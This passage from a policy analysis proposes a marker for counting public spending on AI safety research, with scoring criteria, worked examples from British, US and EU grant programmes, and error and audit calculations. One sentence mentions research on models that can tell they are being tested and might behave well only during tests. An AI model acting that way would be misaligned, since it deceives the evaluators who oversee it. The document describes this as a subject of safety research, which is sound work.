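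The most promising sign of a real effect in India is the instruction to put women's names on PMAY-G houses, which can transfer property to millions of women at almost no cost. The government now cites that instruction to defend the scheme's place in Part A, which is for schemes classed as wholly for women. If officials issued the instruction partly because of that classification, the label changed who owns the houses without changing the amount spent. But the government has not explained in its replies to parliament why officials issued it, and they may have had other reasons.

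## A draft marker for AI safety spending

Most of the parts for an AI safety marker already exist in other systems. The draft below takes its scores from the Rio markers, its requirement for written evidence from the adaptation and gender markers, and its way of counting money from the development banks' component method. It doesn't use the EU's fixed coefficients for categories of spending, because safety research has no category of its own in the EU's lists. Officials would apply the marker to individual projects, usually grants, and only to public money.

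### A text to refer to

Officials need an agreed list of aims to score a project against. The Rio markers take their aims from treaties. A project qualifies for the biodiversity marker, for instance, if it serves at least one of the three objectives of the UN's biodiversity convention. No treaty sets such aims for AI safety research, but three texts could supply some of them.

The nearest legal equivalent is a treaty that the Council of Europe (2024), Europe's main human rights organisation, opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties must protect equality and privacy, promote the reliability of AI systems, and identify and reduce the risks these systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also report regularly on what they have done. But these obligations do not require them to fund research, and the treaty doesn't mention biological weapons or AI systems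 that escape human control. It also doesn't cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

The research exclusion matters less than it seems, because it limits what governments must regulate, and a marker could still record whether a project serves the treaty's aims. A grant for more reliable AI would help a government keep its promise on reliability even if the system were years from release. The lack of ratifications is a bigger problem. The EU ratified the treaty in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 other signatories, including Britain and the United States, and no ratifications by any of them.

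Governments have had more say in a regular scientific review of AI risks. For the latest edition, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do a wide variety of tasks) into three groups:

- malicious use, such as fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
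- malfunctions, which include unreliable systems and loss of human control
- systemic risks, meaning effects on jobs and on people's autonomy.

This is a good list of harms, but it isn't a list of research aims, and the report makes no policy recommendations. Its scope also changes between editions. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. A marker tied to "the latest edition" would have stopped counting privacy research in 2026, even though no project had changed.

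The best match for research is the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities drawn up at a conference that the Singapore government organises. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divide technical safety research into risk assessment, developing trustworthy systems, control after release, and societal resilience when prevention fails. They hope the list will inform research funding, a use close to the purpose of a marker. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

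No government has to follow the Singapore Consensus, however, and some contributors work for companies whose own research it might favour. Its categories also change between editions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) had three areas instead of four and treated monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem as part of control. A year later, that monitoring had moved to societal resilience.

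| | Council of Europe treaty | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of text | Treaty, one ratification | Scientific review with government-nominated advisers | Researchers' agreement |
| What it offers a marker | Legal aims | A list of harms | A list of research topics |
| Fairness and privacy | Central | Mostly outside the 2026 scope | Not a separate area |
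| Systems covered | All AI, except defence and most unreleased systems | General-purpose AI | General-purpose AI |

To apply the draft marker, an official would look for both a harm of the kind described in the International AI Safety Report and an activity of the kind described in the Singapore Consensus. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and sits on the steering committee of the consensus, and several other people worked on both, so the two documents are not independent endorsements of the same agenda.

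A marker's definition would need to specify the edition it uses. The OECD has handled this problem with its biodiversity marker, updating the definition in 2024 to reflect the global framework that the biodiversity convention's members adopted in 2022. A finance ministry could use the 2026 editions for a whole budget period and announce any change before the next period begins.

### What counts as AI safety research

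The draft counts technical research in five fields. An official picks the one that fits the project's safety work best.

| Field | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | Methods that make a model act as its developers intend, or that catch and stop it when it doesn't | Teaching a model a new commercial skill |
| Interpretability | Working out how a model's internal processes produce its behaviour, to find or prevent unsafe behaviour | Using the same tools only to make a model faster |
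| Dangerous-capability testing | Measuring whether a model could help with a cyberattack or evade oversight | General tests of mathematics or coding |
| Robustness | Keeping a system safe in unusual or hostile conditions | Raising accuracy on standard tests |
| Protection against misuse | Safeguards against harmful requests, and ways to stop people removing them | Ordinary computer security at a university |

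The fields overlap. Song and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The filter's area depends on whether it counts as part of the AI system. Under the draft marker, assigning spending to the wrong field would distort the breakdown by field but not the total.

The boundary between safety and capability research has a larger effect on the total. A more capable model often makes fewer mistakes, so almost any AI project could claim to improve safety. The US National Science Foundation's 2023 call for grant applications, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. The draft adopts that rule. It won't settle every case, because a method for making models follow instructions can serve safety and sales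 equally well, but it makes applicants say what the safety work is.

The draft marker counts work on the safety of single-purpose systems, such as software that drives a car or reads X-rays, because these systems can hurt people. The Singapore Consensus leaves them out. The draft requires officials to record whether the work concerns general-purpose or single-purpose AI, so users who care only about the most powerful models can filter out the single-purpose work.

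The draft excludes most research on societal resilience. The Singapore Consensus now recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing vulnerable software faster. Both would help against attackers whether or not they use AI, and spending on one large biosecurity programme could exceed the total for all five fields. Monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, is specific enough to AI to count under control. The draft also excludes policy research, as the consensus does, though a ministry could reasonably give it its own code.

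### Fairness, privacy and "trustworthy AI"

Researchers and governments disagree about whether work on biased or intrusive AI is safety research. Counting fairness and privacy work as safety almost doubles safety's share of the National Science Foundation's AI grants, according to figures from the Federation of American Scientists.

Those who want to include fairness and privacy can point out that the harm is already happening. A government AI system that wrongly refuses benefits to people from one ethnic group has failed in a way that matters to them at least as much as a failed laboratory test. The Council of Europe's treaty puts equality, privacy and reliability side by side. The methods also overlap, since researchers can use interpretability to find out whether a model relies on someone's race. The line between safety and privacy is also hard to draw. For example, the Singapore Consensus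 gives priority to preventing AI "nudification", the faking of naked pictures of real people, which is both a misuse of AI and a gross invasion of privacy.

Opponents of a combined total worry that it could hide how little goes to, say, preventing loss of control. A ministry could double its "AI safety" spending with grants for data protection while its alignment research shrank. These opponents need not think that fairness matters less. Other institutions also work on fairness and privacy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues narrowed their scope partly to complement broader assessments, including one by a new UN scientific panel.

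A single total can't satisfy both groups, so the draft gives fairness and privacy a separate code with the same scores and criteria. Officials record an amount under each code without counting any money twice, so anyone who prefers the wider definition can add the two totals. The split would sometimes be arbitrary. For example, researchers in California and Illinois have a grant from NSF's safety programme to develop ways to check that AI-generated sequences obey safety constraints, and they expect the work to prevent discrimination as well as unexpected failures. An official would have to divide that budget by judgement, or put all of it under the aim the researchers emphasise most.

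The draft marker assigns no code to "trustworthy AI" because the phrase can mean fairness, reliability, security, legal compliance or quality. An official should ask which of these the project is about.

### The criteria

An official would answer six questions from the documents that the funder used to approve the project.

1. Has someone read the documents to look for AI safety? If not, leave the score blank, which means "not screened".
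2. Do the documents name a specific harm that an AI system could cause?
3. Do they state an objective of finding, understanding or reducing that harm?
4. Does the project pay for at least one activity aimed at that harm, with an output that someone else could check?
5. Does the activity go beyond obeying safety regulations, following normal good practice, and making the project's own product fit for use?
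6. Would the funder have paid for the project without the safety objective?

The score is 0 if the answer to any of questions 2 to 5 is "no". If those answers are all "yes", the score depends on question 6. It is 1 (significant objective) if the funder would have paid anyway, and 2 (principal objective) if it would not have.

The blank and the funding test come from the Rio markers. Questions 2 to 4 follow the three steps that the OECD recommends for adaptation projects. The draft makes these questions compulsory because applicants can easily add the phrase "safe AI" to a grant application, just as they can add "climate resilience". The checkable output serves the same purpose as the indicator in the gender equality marker. It might be a set of tests, a published method or a finding that an approach doesn't work.

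Question 5 adapts the OECD's list of claims that don't qualify for a score. It disadvantages AI developers, who do much useful safety work on their own models, but without it the marker would measure little more than how much AI a government funds. Safety work on a project's own system can still pass if the researchers intend to produce a method or result that others can use.

Question 6 leaves out the words "or designed it that way", which make the OECD's version ambiguous. Under the draft, a redesign for safety gets a score of 1.

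Suppose a hospital applies for money to build an AI system that finds tumours in X-rays. If the hospital promises only to follow principles of responsible AI, the application fails at question 2. If it identifies missed tumours on images from unfamiliar scanners as a harm, but plans only the tests required for a medical licence, the application fails at question 5. The project would score 1 if the hospital also paid a team to develop and publish a way for any such system to detect images it can't classify reliably. A grant for that work alone could score 2.

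For every project with a 1 or a 2, the official also records a safety amount, which is the cost of the activities that passed questions 4 and 5 plus their share of overheads. The total is then

S = Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the safety amount of project i. No coefficient appears in the formula, so changing a 1 to a 2 doesn't by itself change the total. Research is well suited to this method because applicants usually have to submit a budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, for example, asks shortlisted applicants for a breakdown of anticipated costs. Where a grant has no such breakdown, the official should leave the amount blank and the ministry should list the grant separately, instead of assuming 40 percent.

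The official scores a project once, when the funder approves it. As with the gender marker, a new phase can get a new score, but nobody can raise an existing grant's score to give a minister a higher figure.

### Trying it on real programmes

Britain's Alignment Project is easy to score. Its published text identifies the harm as powerful AI systems acting in ways people can't understand or control, and limits funding to work that would reduce the risks from misaligned systems. Its two priority questions are how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The fund would not exist without the aim of reducing these risks, so its grants should score 2.

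A keyword search might miss some safety grants. According to the AI Security Institute, the first 60 projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science. A short description of a theorem might not mention safety, but the official who approved the grant would know that it was relevant, because the institute judged the relevance of every application. Other grants are easy to identify from their titles. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a two-year project on whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Models that can tell might behave well only during tests.

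The amount to tag is harder to settle than the score, because the fund mixes public and private money. It had £15 million when it opened in July 2025. If Britain tagged all of the fund's later total of £27 million, its safety spending through the fund would appear to have grown by 80 percent, although OpenAI alone supplied nearly half of the increase. Each public body should therefore tag only what it paid. The UK AI Security Institute also lists cloud computing and venture capital among the benefits for grant holders, and neither should count if a private company provides it.

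The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme would score 2 as well. It offered $20 million over two years for systems that come with rigorous evidence of their safety. Applicants had to describe the safety property they wanted, the conditions under which it would hold and how they would check it. The NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a safety plan or a validation plan, so a funder can evidently require the kind of evidence needed to answer questions 2 to 4. The private funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the programme, so the NSF would have to subtract whatever they paid.

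The amount these grants add to the total depends on the marker's scope. The NSF announced the first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million. Only two have generative AI as their main subject. The others concern self-driving cars, robots, power grids or general methods for systems that learn. If the awards were of equal size, restricting the marker to general-purpose AI would cut the amount to about $2 million. The draft counts all 11 but records general-purpose and single-purpose work separately. The programme's definition of safety is narrower than the draft's because it excludes protection against deliberate attackers.

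Some cases from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, are less obvious. *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, a call listed in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, names both capabilities and risks in its title. Its text says that older ways of testing models often miss some of their abilities. A better test of how well a model writes business reports would fit that description but have no safety aim, whereas a test of whether a model can help plan a cyberattack would have one. Ideal-ist's guide to the call, published under the same title, lists new assessment and validation methods among the expected outcomes, and these could serve either purpose. Officials should score each project the call funds rather than the call itself, and the scores could run from 0 to 2.

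Another call is for accurate, robust and trustworthy generative AI for robots, "hence in line with the AI Act requirements", as CORDIS quotes it. Complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, isn't enough under question 5. But the call also covers protection against physical risks and digital attacks, and it gives preference to general tools over narrow solutions. A project that developed a reusable way to stop robots from injuring people could get a 1, while one that made its own robot accurate enough to pass an inspection would get a 0.

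A call for a large AI model for science, also listed by CORDIS, is the hardest to score. Its tasks include identifying and assessing the risks of misuse of the model, and planning how to make the model public. The call therefore names a harm and an activity, and passes questions 2 to 4. But the assessment covers only the model that the project creates, so the call fails question 5 and scores 0. Some people will disagree, because a careful study of how scientists' AI might help someone poison people is worth having. If the researchers also planned to publish a method for assessing other scientific models, the project would score 1 and the cost of that work would count.

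By contrast, another call listed by CORDIS is for general-purpose models that raise productivity and improve decisions in fields such as healthcare and manufacturing. It encourages mixed teams so that assessments capture the models' real capabilities and risks. This is advice about who should take part and names no particular harm, so a project that added nothing more would score 0.

| Programme | Draft score | What decides it |
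|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 2 | The fund exists to reduce a named harm |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2 | Every project needs a safety plan |
| Horizon Europe: assessing general-purpose AI | 0, 1 or 2 | Whether the project tests for harm or for skill |
| Horizon Europe: generative AI in robots | 0 or 1 | Whether the work goes beyond legal compliance |
| Horizon Europe: AI model for science | 0, sometimes 1 | Whether others can use the misuse research |
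| Horizon Europe: productive general-purpose models | 0 | No specific harm |

The two programmes that clearly score 2 are easy to find without a marker because of their names and purposes. The marker would add the most information for the Horizon Europe projects, but those are also the projects whose scores two officials are most likely to disagree on.

### An invented portfolio of 100 million

A small invented portfolio shows how much the method of counting matters. Suppose a research ministry spends 100 million on six AI projects:

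| Project | Budget (millions) | Score | Safety amount (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Safety testing of AI models | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Medical AI with a robustness task | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| General-purpose model with an alignment task | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Computing facility with safety terms of use | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Crop forecasting | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 15 |

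The facility's terms of use forbid dangerous experiments, but this is a rule for users, not research, so the facility gets a 0. Under the OECD's gender handbook, a sports centre with separate toilets for girls likewise scores 0 if it does nothing to get girls involved in sport. But an official in a hurry could easily see "safety" in the facility's documents and enter a 1. The last column below shows how that error would affect each total.

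| Method | Calculation | Total (millions) | Total if the facility scores 1 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal projects only | 4 + 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Significant projects at 40% | 10 + 0.40 × 35 | 24 | 44 |
| Significant projects at 100% | 10 + 35 | 45 | 95 |
| Components | 10 + 3 + 2 | 15 | 15 |

Even with every score correct, the 40 percent method gives a total 60 percent higher than the sum of the components. It counts 14 million of the 35 million budgeted for the medical and general-purpose projects, which spend 5 million on safety. A coefficient of about 14 percent (5 ÷ 35) would have given the correct total. The 14 percent comes from invented figures, but it is within the range of climate shares that the Netherlands found when it assessed some programmes individually.

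One wrong score for the facility then adds 20 million to the reported safety spending, twice the combined budget of the two dedicated safety projects. The error could also make the ministry appear to meet a target it had missed, such as the one-third share that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed. The ministry would report 44 percent while spending 15 percent on safety.

This error leaves the component total unchanged only if the official enters a safety amount of zero for the facility. An invented amount would distort the total. Honest errors in the amounts distort it less. If officials overestimated the amounts for both safety tasks by half, the component total would rise from 15 to 17.5 million.

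Counting only principal projects also has a weakness. If the ministry described its general-purpose model as an alignment project and scored it 2, the principal-only total would rise from 10 million to 25 million. The component total would stay at 15 million as long as the official still recorded the 2 million that the alignment task costs. The draft therefore asks for a safety amount even when the score is 2.

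The facility could also score 1 legitimately if its founding documents named a harm and reserved a tenth of its computing time for research on it. Its safety amount would then be 5 million. The component total would rise to 20 million, and the 40 percent total would rise to 44 million, the same as after the mistake. If the two safety projects paid the facility for that time from their grants, the ministry would have to subtract the payments to avoid counting them twice.

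### What to publish

The ministry should publish the 10 million and 15 million figures together. The lower figure covers work that exists only because of AI safety. The higher figure adds safety work inside other projects and is the better estimate of total spending. Publishing only the lower figure would penalise a ministry for building safety research into its medical and general-purpose projects. However, the higher figure depends on cost estimates that outsiders will find hard to check.

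A full entry for this portfolio would look like this:

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Projects funded for AI safety (score 2) | 10 |
| Safety work within other projects (score 1) | 5 |
| **Total AI safety research** | **15** |
| Full budget of the projects with a score of 1 | 35 |
| Screened, no qualifying safety aim (score 0) | 55 |
| Not screened | 0 |

The last line matters even though it is zero here, because if nobody had screened the computing facility, the 15 million would be 30 percent of the screened budget but 15 percent of the whole, and the ministry could report whichever share looked better. The ministry should also show fairness and privacy as a single separate amount and report the split between general-purpose and single-purpose AI. That split would be 12 million and 3 million if the two dedicated projects concern general-purpose models.

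The 40 percent total should not be an official figure, because nothing about the projects supports that percentage. Analysts who want to compare it with climate data can still calculate it from the 10 million and 35 million figures.

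## Errors an AI safety marker would inherit and ways to limit them

An AI safety marker would probably overstate safety spending even if officials scored nearly every grant correctly. Safety is a small part of AI research, so if officials mistakenly tag a few percent of ordinary AI grants as safety, those grants can outnumber the safety grants they tag correctly.

### Safety's share of AI research

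The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a classifier to identify safety articles among academic papers on AI. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, about 2 percent of all AI research. ETO defines safety research broadly, as work to ensure that AI systems do their intended job with minimal harmful side effects in real use. The definition includes research on bias and explainability but excludes most privacy research and general improvements in accuracy. The count omits secret research and articles published only in Chinese. Newer country figures in ETO's *AI safety* imply about 56,000 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, but there is no matching total for all AI research.

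*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* defined safety more narrowly than ETO but found a higher share. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, with fairness and general reliability in separate categories. Safety made up 4.2 percent of the papers overall, and its share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The difference probably comes from the later years and the choice of conferences. Both sources count papers, not money, and a safety paper may cost far less than one that required training a large model.

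### A thousand grants

Take 1,000 AI grants of equal size, of which 20 are truly for safety. Suppose scorers catch 90 percent of these and wrongly tag 5 percent of the other 980. The number of tagged grants is

0.90 × 20 + 0.05 × 980 = 18 + 49 = 67

The reported share is 6.7 percent instead of 2 percent, and 73 percent of the tags are wrong, about as high as the highest estimates for climate aid. Yet these scorers got 949 of the 1,000 grants right. An official who never tagged anything would get 980 right, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a marker for something rare.

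With the same scorers, the error shrinks as safety becomes more common:

| True share | Reported share | Tags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 4% | 8.4% | 43% |
| 8% | 11.8% | 61% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 89% |

The wrong tags also understate growth. If a government doubled safety's true share from 2 to 4 percent, the reported share would rise by only a quarter.

Recording a safety amount for each project, as the draft marker requires, reduces the error from wrongly tagged grants. If officials enter the full budget of the 18 genuine grants and a tenth of the budget of the 49 wrongly tagged ones, the reported share is 2.3 percent. If they instead counted those 49 at 40 percent, it would be 3.8 percent.

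### Recovering the true share from an audit

Let p be the true share, r the reported share, a the proportion of safety grants that scorers catch, and b the proportion of other grants that they rightly leave untagged. Then

r = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (r + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1) = (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for imperfect medical tests. An auditor can estimate a and b by rescoring a random sample of grants and comparing the new scores with the original ones.

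The formula is very sensitive to b. If the auditor estimated b at 94 percent instead of 95, the corrected share would be 0.8 percent, and at 96 percent it would be 3.1 percent. The proportion of safety grants that scorers identify is also hard to measure, because a random sample of 200 grants would contain only about four safety grants.

Auditors can do better by rereading all 67 tagged grants and a random 200 of the 933 untagged ones. Each missed safety grant in that sample represents about 4.7 among all the untagged grants (933 ÷ 200). The sample has a 62 percent chance of containing neither of the two missed grants, which would give an estimate of 1.8 percent. If it contains one, the estimate is 2.3 percent.

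Auditors need the full project documents to check tags. In climate aid, using a small sample that experts had scored from detailed documents lowered the estimated rate of overtagging from 75 to 32 percent.

### Work that improves both safety and capability

Even an auditor with every document may struggle to classify research that makes a model both safer and more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how often safety and capability rise together on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, which captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks.

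| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers people would prefer | 79% |
| GCG | It resists automatically generated attacks | −28% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It avoids social stereotypes | −37% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
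| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated highly with capability. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average. A developer could therefore engage in what they call "safetywashing" by training a larger model and presenting its better TruthfulQA score as progress on safety.

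A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study by its authors, objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so past safety research could have produced some of the correlation. A co-author agreed that the correlations depend on the models tested and don't prove an intrinsic link, but defended them as a practical starting point.

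The same summary describes the ideal result of safety research as training methods that make safety rise with capability. A marker that excluded work on every benchmark highly correlated with capability would therefore penalise research that achieved this.

Later studies support the concern but complicate it. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same concept, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. One popular bias measure seemed to test reasoning instead. The results held for older and newer models.

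Whether a safety benchmark for AI agents mostly measures general capability can depend on how researchers calculate the score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark that asks models to judge whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test when they covered both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they covered just the safe ones. On the benchmark's headline measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models.

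*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured three distinct abilities across 134 models, so safety isn't a single quantity. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general capability gains would predict.

These studies all test models, so they can't show how many grants are mislabelled. They do suggest asking applicants who promise a better benchmark score whether a larger model would achieve the same improvement without the research. If it would, the project needs some other safety output to qualify.

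Genuine safety research can advance capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that developers may reuse safety methods to make a system more suitable for release. A respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered research priorities, worried that research on predicting new AI abilities could help create dangerous ones. Grants for such work can meet the draft criteria because the marker records a project's purpose. Judging whether the spending made the world safer on balance would require other evidence.

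### Who would overtag

Applicants have a reason to call their work safety research if funders reward it. Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one source of safetywashing, though they give no figures. A dispute over a different label provides better evidence. In 2025 the US Senate's commerce committee published a list of over 3,400 National Science Foundation (NSF) grants, worth more than $2.05 billion, with *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said the grants promoted diversity programmes or "neo-Marxist" ideas.

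A hand check in Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* found that most of the grants in the database were not "woke science". Roughly 90 percent of the errors were ordinary science projects whose summaries included a sentence about helping women or minorities, which the writer assumed was added to please the funder. An applicant for an AI grant could just as easily add a sentence about safety to the project summary.

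Language models make it easier to write a proposal that appears to meet the marker's criteria, since an applicant could ask a model to revise the text until it does. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) notes that words these models overuse have become more common in journal abstracts and peer reviews.

Agencies and ministers benefit from reporting more safety spending, especially if they have a target to meet. A government that promised to spend a third of its AI research money on safety, when the true share was between 2 and 8 percent, would have to increase that spending several times over or stretch the definition. Under the draft marker, an agency could also add 7 million to the total by claiming half of a 20 million medical project as safety spending when only 3 million was spent on safety.

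### Who would undertag

Some officials may prefer to avoid the word "safety". Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*), and the US AI Safety Institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the grants website Granted. A new name could affect which projects staff think of as safety, though it doesn't prove that the work changed.

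A public label can also put a grant at risk. The University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* reports that US agencies relied heavily on keyword searches when cancelling grants to University of California researchers. The NSF told a court that it took its search terms from an earlier report by Cruz. Those searches covered subjects such as diversity and green energy, not AI safety. But a researcher who has seen colleagues lose grants over a word might avoid the next controversial term, and a sympathetic grant officer might score the project 0.

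Secret work is also missing, because defence and intelligence agencies may be unable to publish a project's title, let alone how much it spends on safety. They could report one combined figure for classified projects, but outsiders could not check it.

Undertagging would barely show in the reported total if overtagging continued. Suppose scorers in the example caught nine of the 20 safety grants instead of 18 and still made 49 wrong tags. The reported share would fall only from 6.7 to 5.8 percent, even though scorers would have missed half of the safety grants they used to catch.

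### Outside scorers and published reasons

Having someone other than the spender assign the score removes the most direct incentive to overtag, but it doesn't guarantee consistent scores. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which the correlation between reviewers was only 0.2. Those reviewers were judging quality, though, which is more subjective than deciding what a project is about.

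Classification is easier with fewer categories. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people independently coded the same software engineering papers. They agreed on 86 percent when choosing among three types of research but on only 66 percent when choosing among 22 research problems. An AI safety marker's score is therefore likely to be more reliable than a detailed breakdown by field.

Scoring could add little work where outside reviewers already read the applications. The AI Security Institute used more than 150 external experts to assess over 300 applications for its Systemic AI Safety Grants, and each expert could have added a score. Elsewhere, scorers could read abstracts, which takes little time. In a trial for *When AI Meets Science* (2026), experienced researchers needed about half a minute to identify the methods in an abstract and decide whether they involved AI. At that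 speed, three people could each read the same 1,000 abstracts in about 28 working hours in total. Judging why a funder approved a grant would take longer and require more documents.

Publishing a short justification for every score would let others find mistakes. The hand check of the Senate list was possible only because the committee published its database. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* goes further by publishing the classifier's reasoning for every safety paper and inviting corrections. For the draft marker, one or two sentences could identify the harm, the activity and the reason for the safety amount. Ministries would also have to publish reasons for some zeros, since outsiders can't otherwise find missed grants. The main drawback is that a public list of safety grants would also help anyone who wants to cancel them.

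### Language-model checks

Language models can classify research texts about as consistently as people can. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, a model agreed with each human coder about as often as the two coders agreed with each other. In *When AI Meets Science*, a model searched 911 abstracts for research methods. It found 99.1 percent of the methods that human coders had agreed on, and 90.5 percent of its findings were correct. Results have been somewhat weaker for longer documents. *AI for Climate Finance* (2025) tested a system on 25 development bank documents. The system found 83 percent of the relevant investments, and 89 percent of its findings were correct.

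None of these tests involved AI safety grants, and their results would not carry over directly to such a rare subject. For nine out of ten tags to be right in the example, a model that caught 18 safety grants could wrongly tag only two of the other 980, an error rate of 0.2 percent. Funders would need to test the model on their own grants, perhaps as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) did for reports of AI accidents and misuse. Two reviewers classified each report separately, settled their differences, and then compared the model's answers with the agreed ones.

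Models also classify mixed projects less accurately. In *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, the preprint of a study of adaptation aid by Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022), the model scored 94 for projects with no adaptation objective and 87 for those with a principal one, but 60 for those with a significant one, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Newer models may well do better, but they can't supply how important safety was to the funder if the text leaves it out.

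The instructions matter as much as the model, because a model told to find a connection will often find one. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting office, used ChatGPT to check National Endowment for the Humanities grants for links to diversity programmes. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants, including one for a centre for AI ethics. A federal judge later ruled the mass cancellation of grants unconstitutional, and SDNY Blog writes that the court found the office had relied heavily on ChatGPT to produce its reasons.

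Reporters at ProPublica used a model more carefully on the Senate list. They asked it how each of the 3,500 projects might fit the committee's description, focused on the cases where it found nothing, and read those summaries themselves (Philip, 2025). Development Initiatives likewise recommends using models to choose which climate projects to review more closely, not to determine their scores.

The same approach could work for AI safety. Suppose a model scores all 1,000 grants with the same error rates as the officials, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Their tags will differ on 97 grants. If a person reads those 97 and always gets them right, 22 grants end up tagged, 20 of them correctly. Alternatively, a second person could reread only the 67 tagged grants and confirm or remove each tag.

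| Check | Grants someone rereads | Resulting share (true share 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.7% |
| A second person must confirm every tag | 67 | 1.9% |
| A model scores everything and a person settles disagreements | 97 | 2.2% |
| Auditors reread all tagged grants and 200 others | 267 | Probably 1.8% or 2.3% |

Confirming the tags looks best in this table partly by luck, because the four genuine safety grants it loses are partly offset by the two or three wrong ones it keeps. The figures for both second opinions also assume that the two people's mistakes are unrelated. If the same stock phrases fooled both people in half of the 49 wrong cases, confirmation would leave the share at about 4.2 percent. An audit costs more, but it is the only check in the table that would reveal this problem, provided the auditors read more than the phrases.

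The model check is probably the best routine safeguard, with a full audit every few years to test it.

### Special rules for very large items

A few large items can dominate a total, as farm payments did in the EU's climate figures. One remedy is to give such items a lower coefficient. At 10 percent instead of 40, the wrongly scored computing facility in the invented portfolio would add 5 million to the total instead of 20 million. But a safety testing centre of the same size would also add only 5 million instead of 50 million.

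Checking large projects more closely is a fairer response to their size. For projects above a certain amount, a ministry could require an itemised safety budget and a second signature. In the invented portfolio, checking the three largest of the six projects would cover 85 percent of the money. Agencies might split projects to stay below the threshold, so the ministry should add together related grants to the same recipient.

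### France's green budget

France has published a "green budget" with its annual budget bill since 2020, according to *Le budget vert*, an official explainer from Vie publique. It is one of the few systems with a score for harmful spending. Officials rate spending and tax breaks as favourable, neutral or unfavourable to each of six environmental objectives: limiting climate change, adapting to it, managing water, reducing waste, preventing pollution and protecting biodiversity. Spending that helps one objective and harms another is "mixed", as with a railway that reduces emissions but cuts through a forest.

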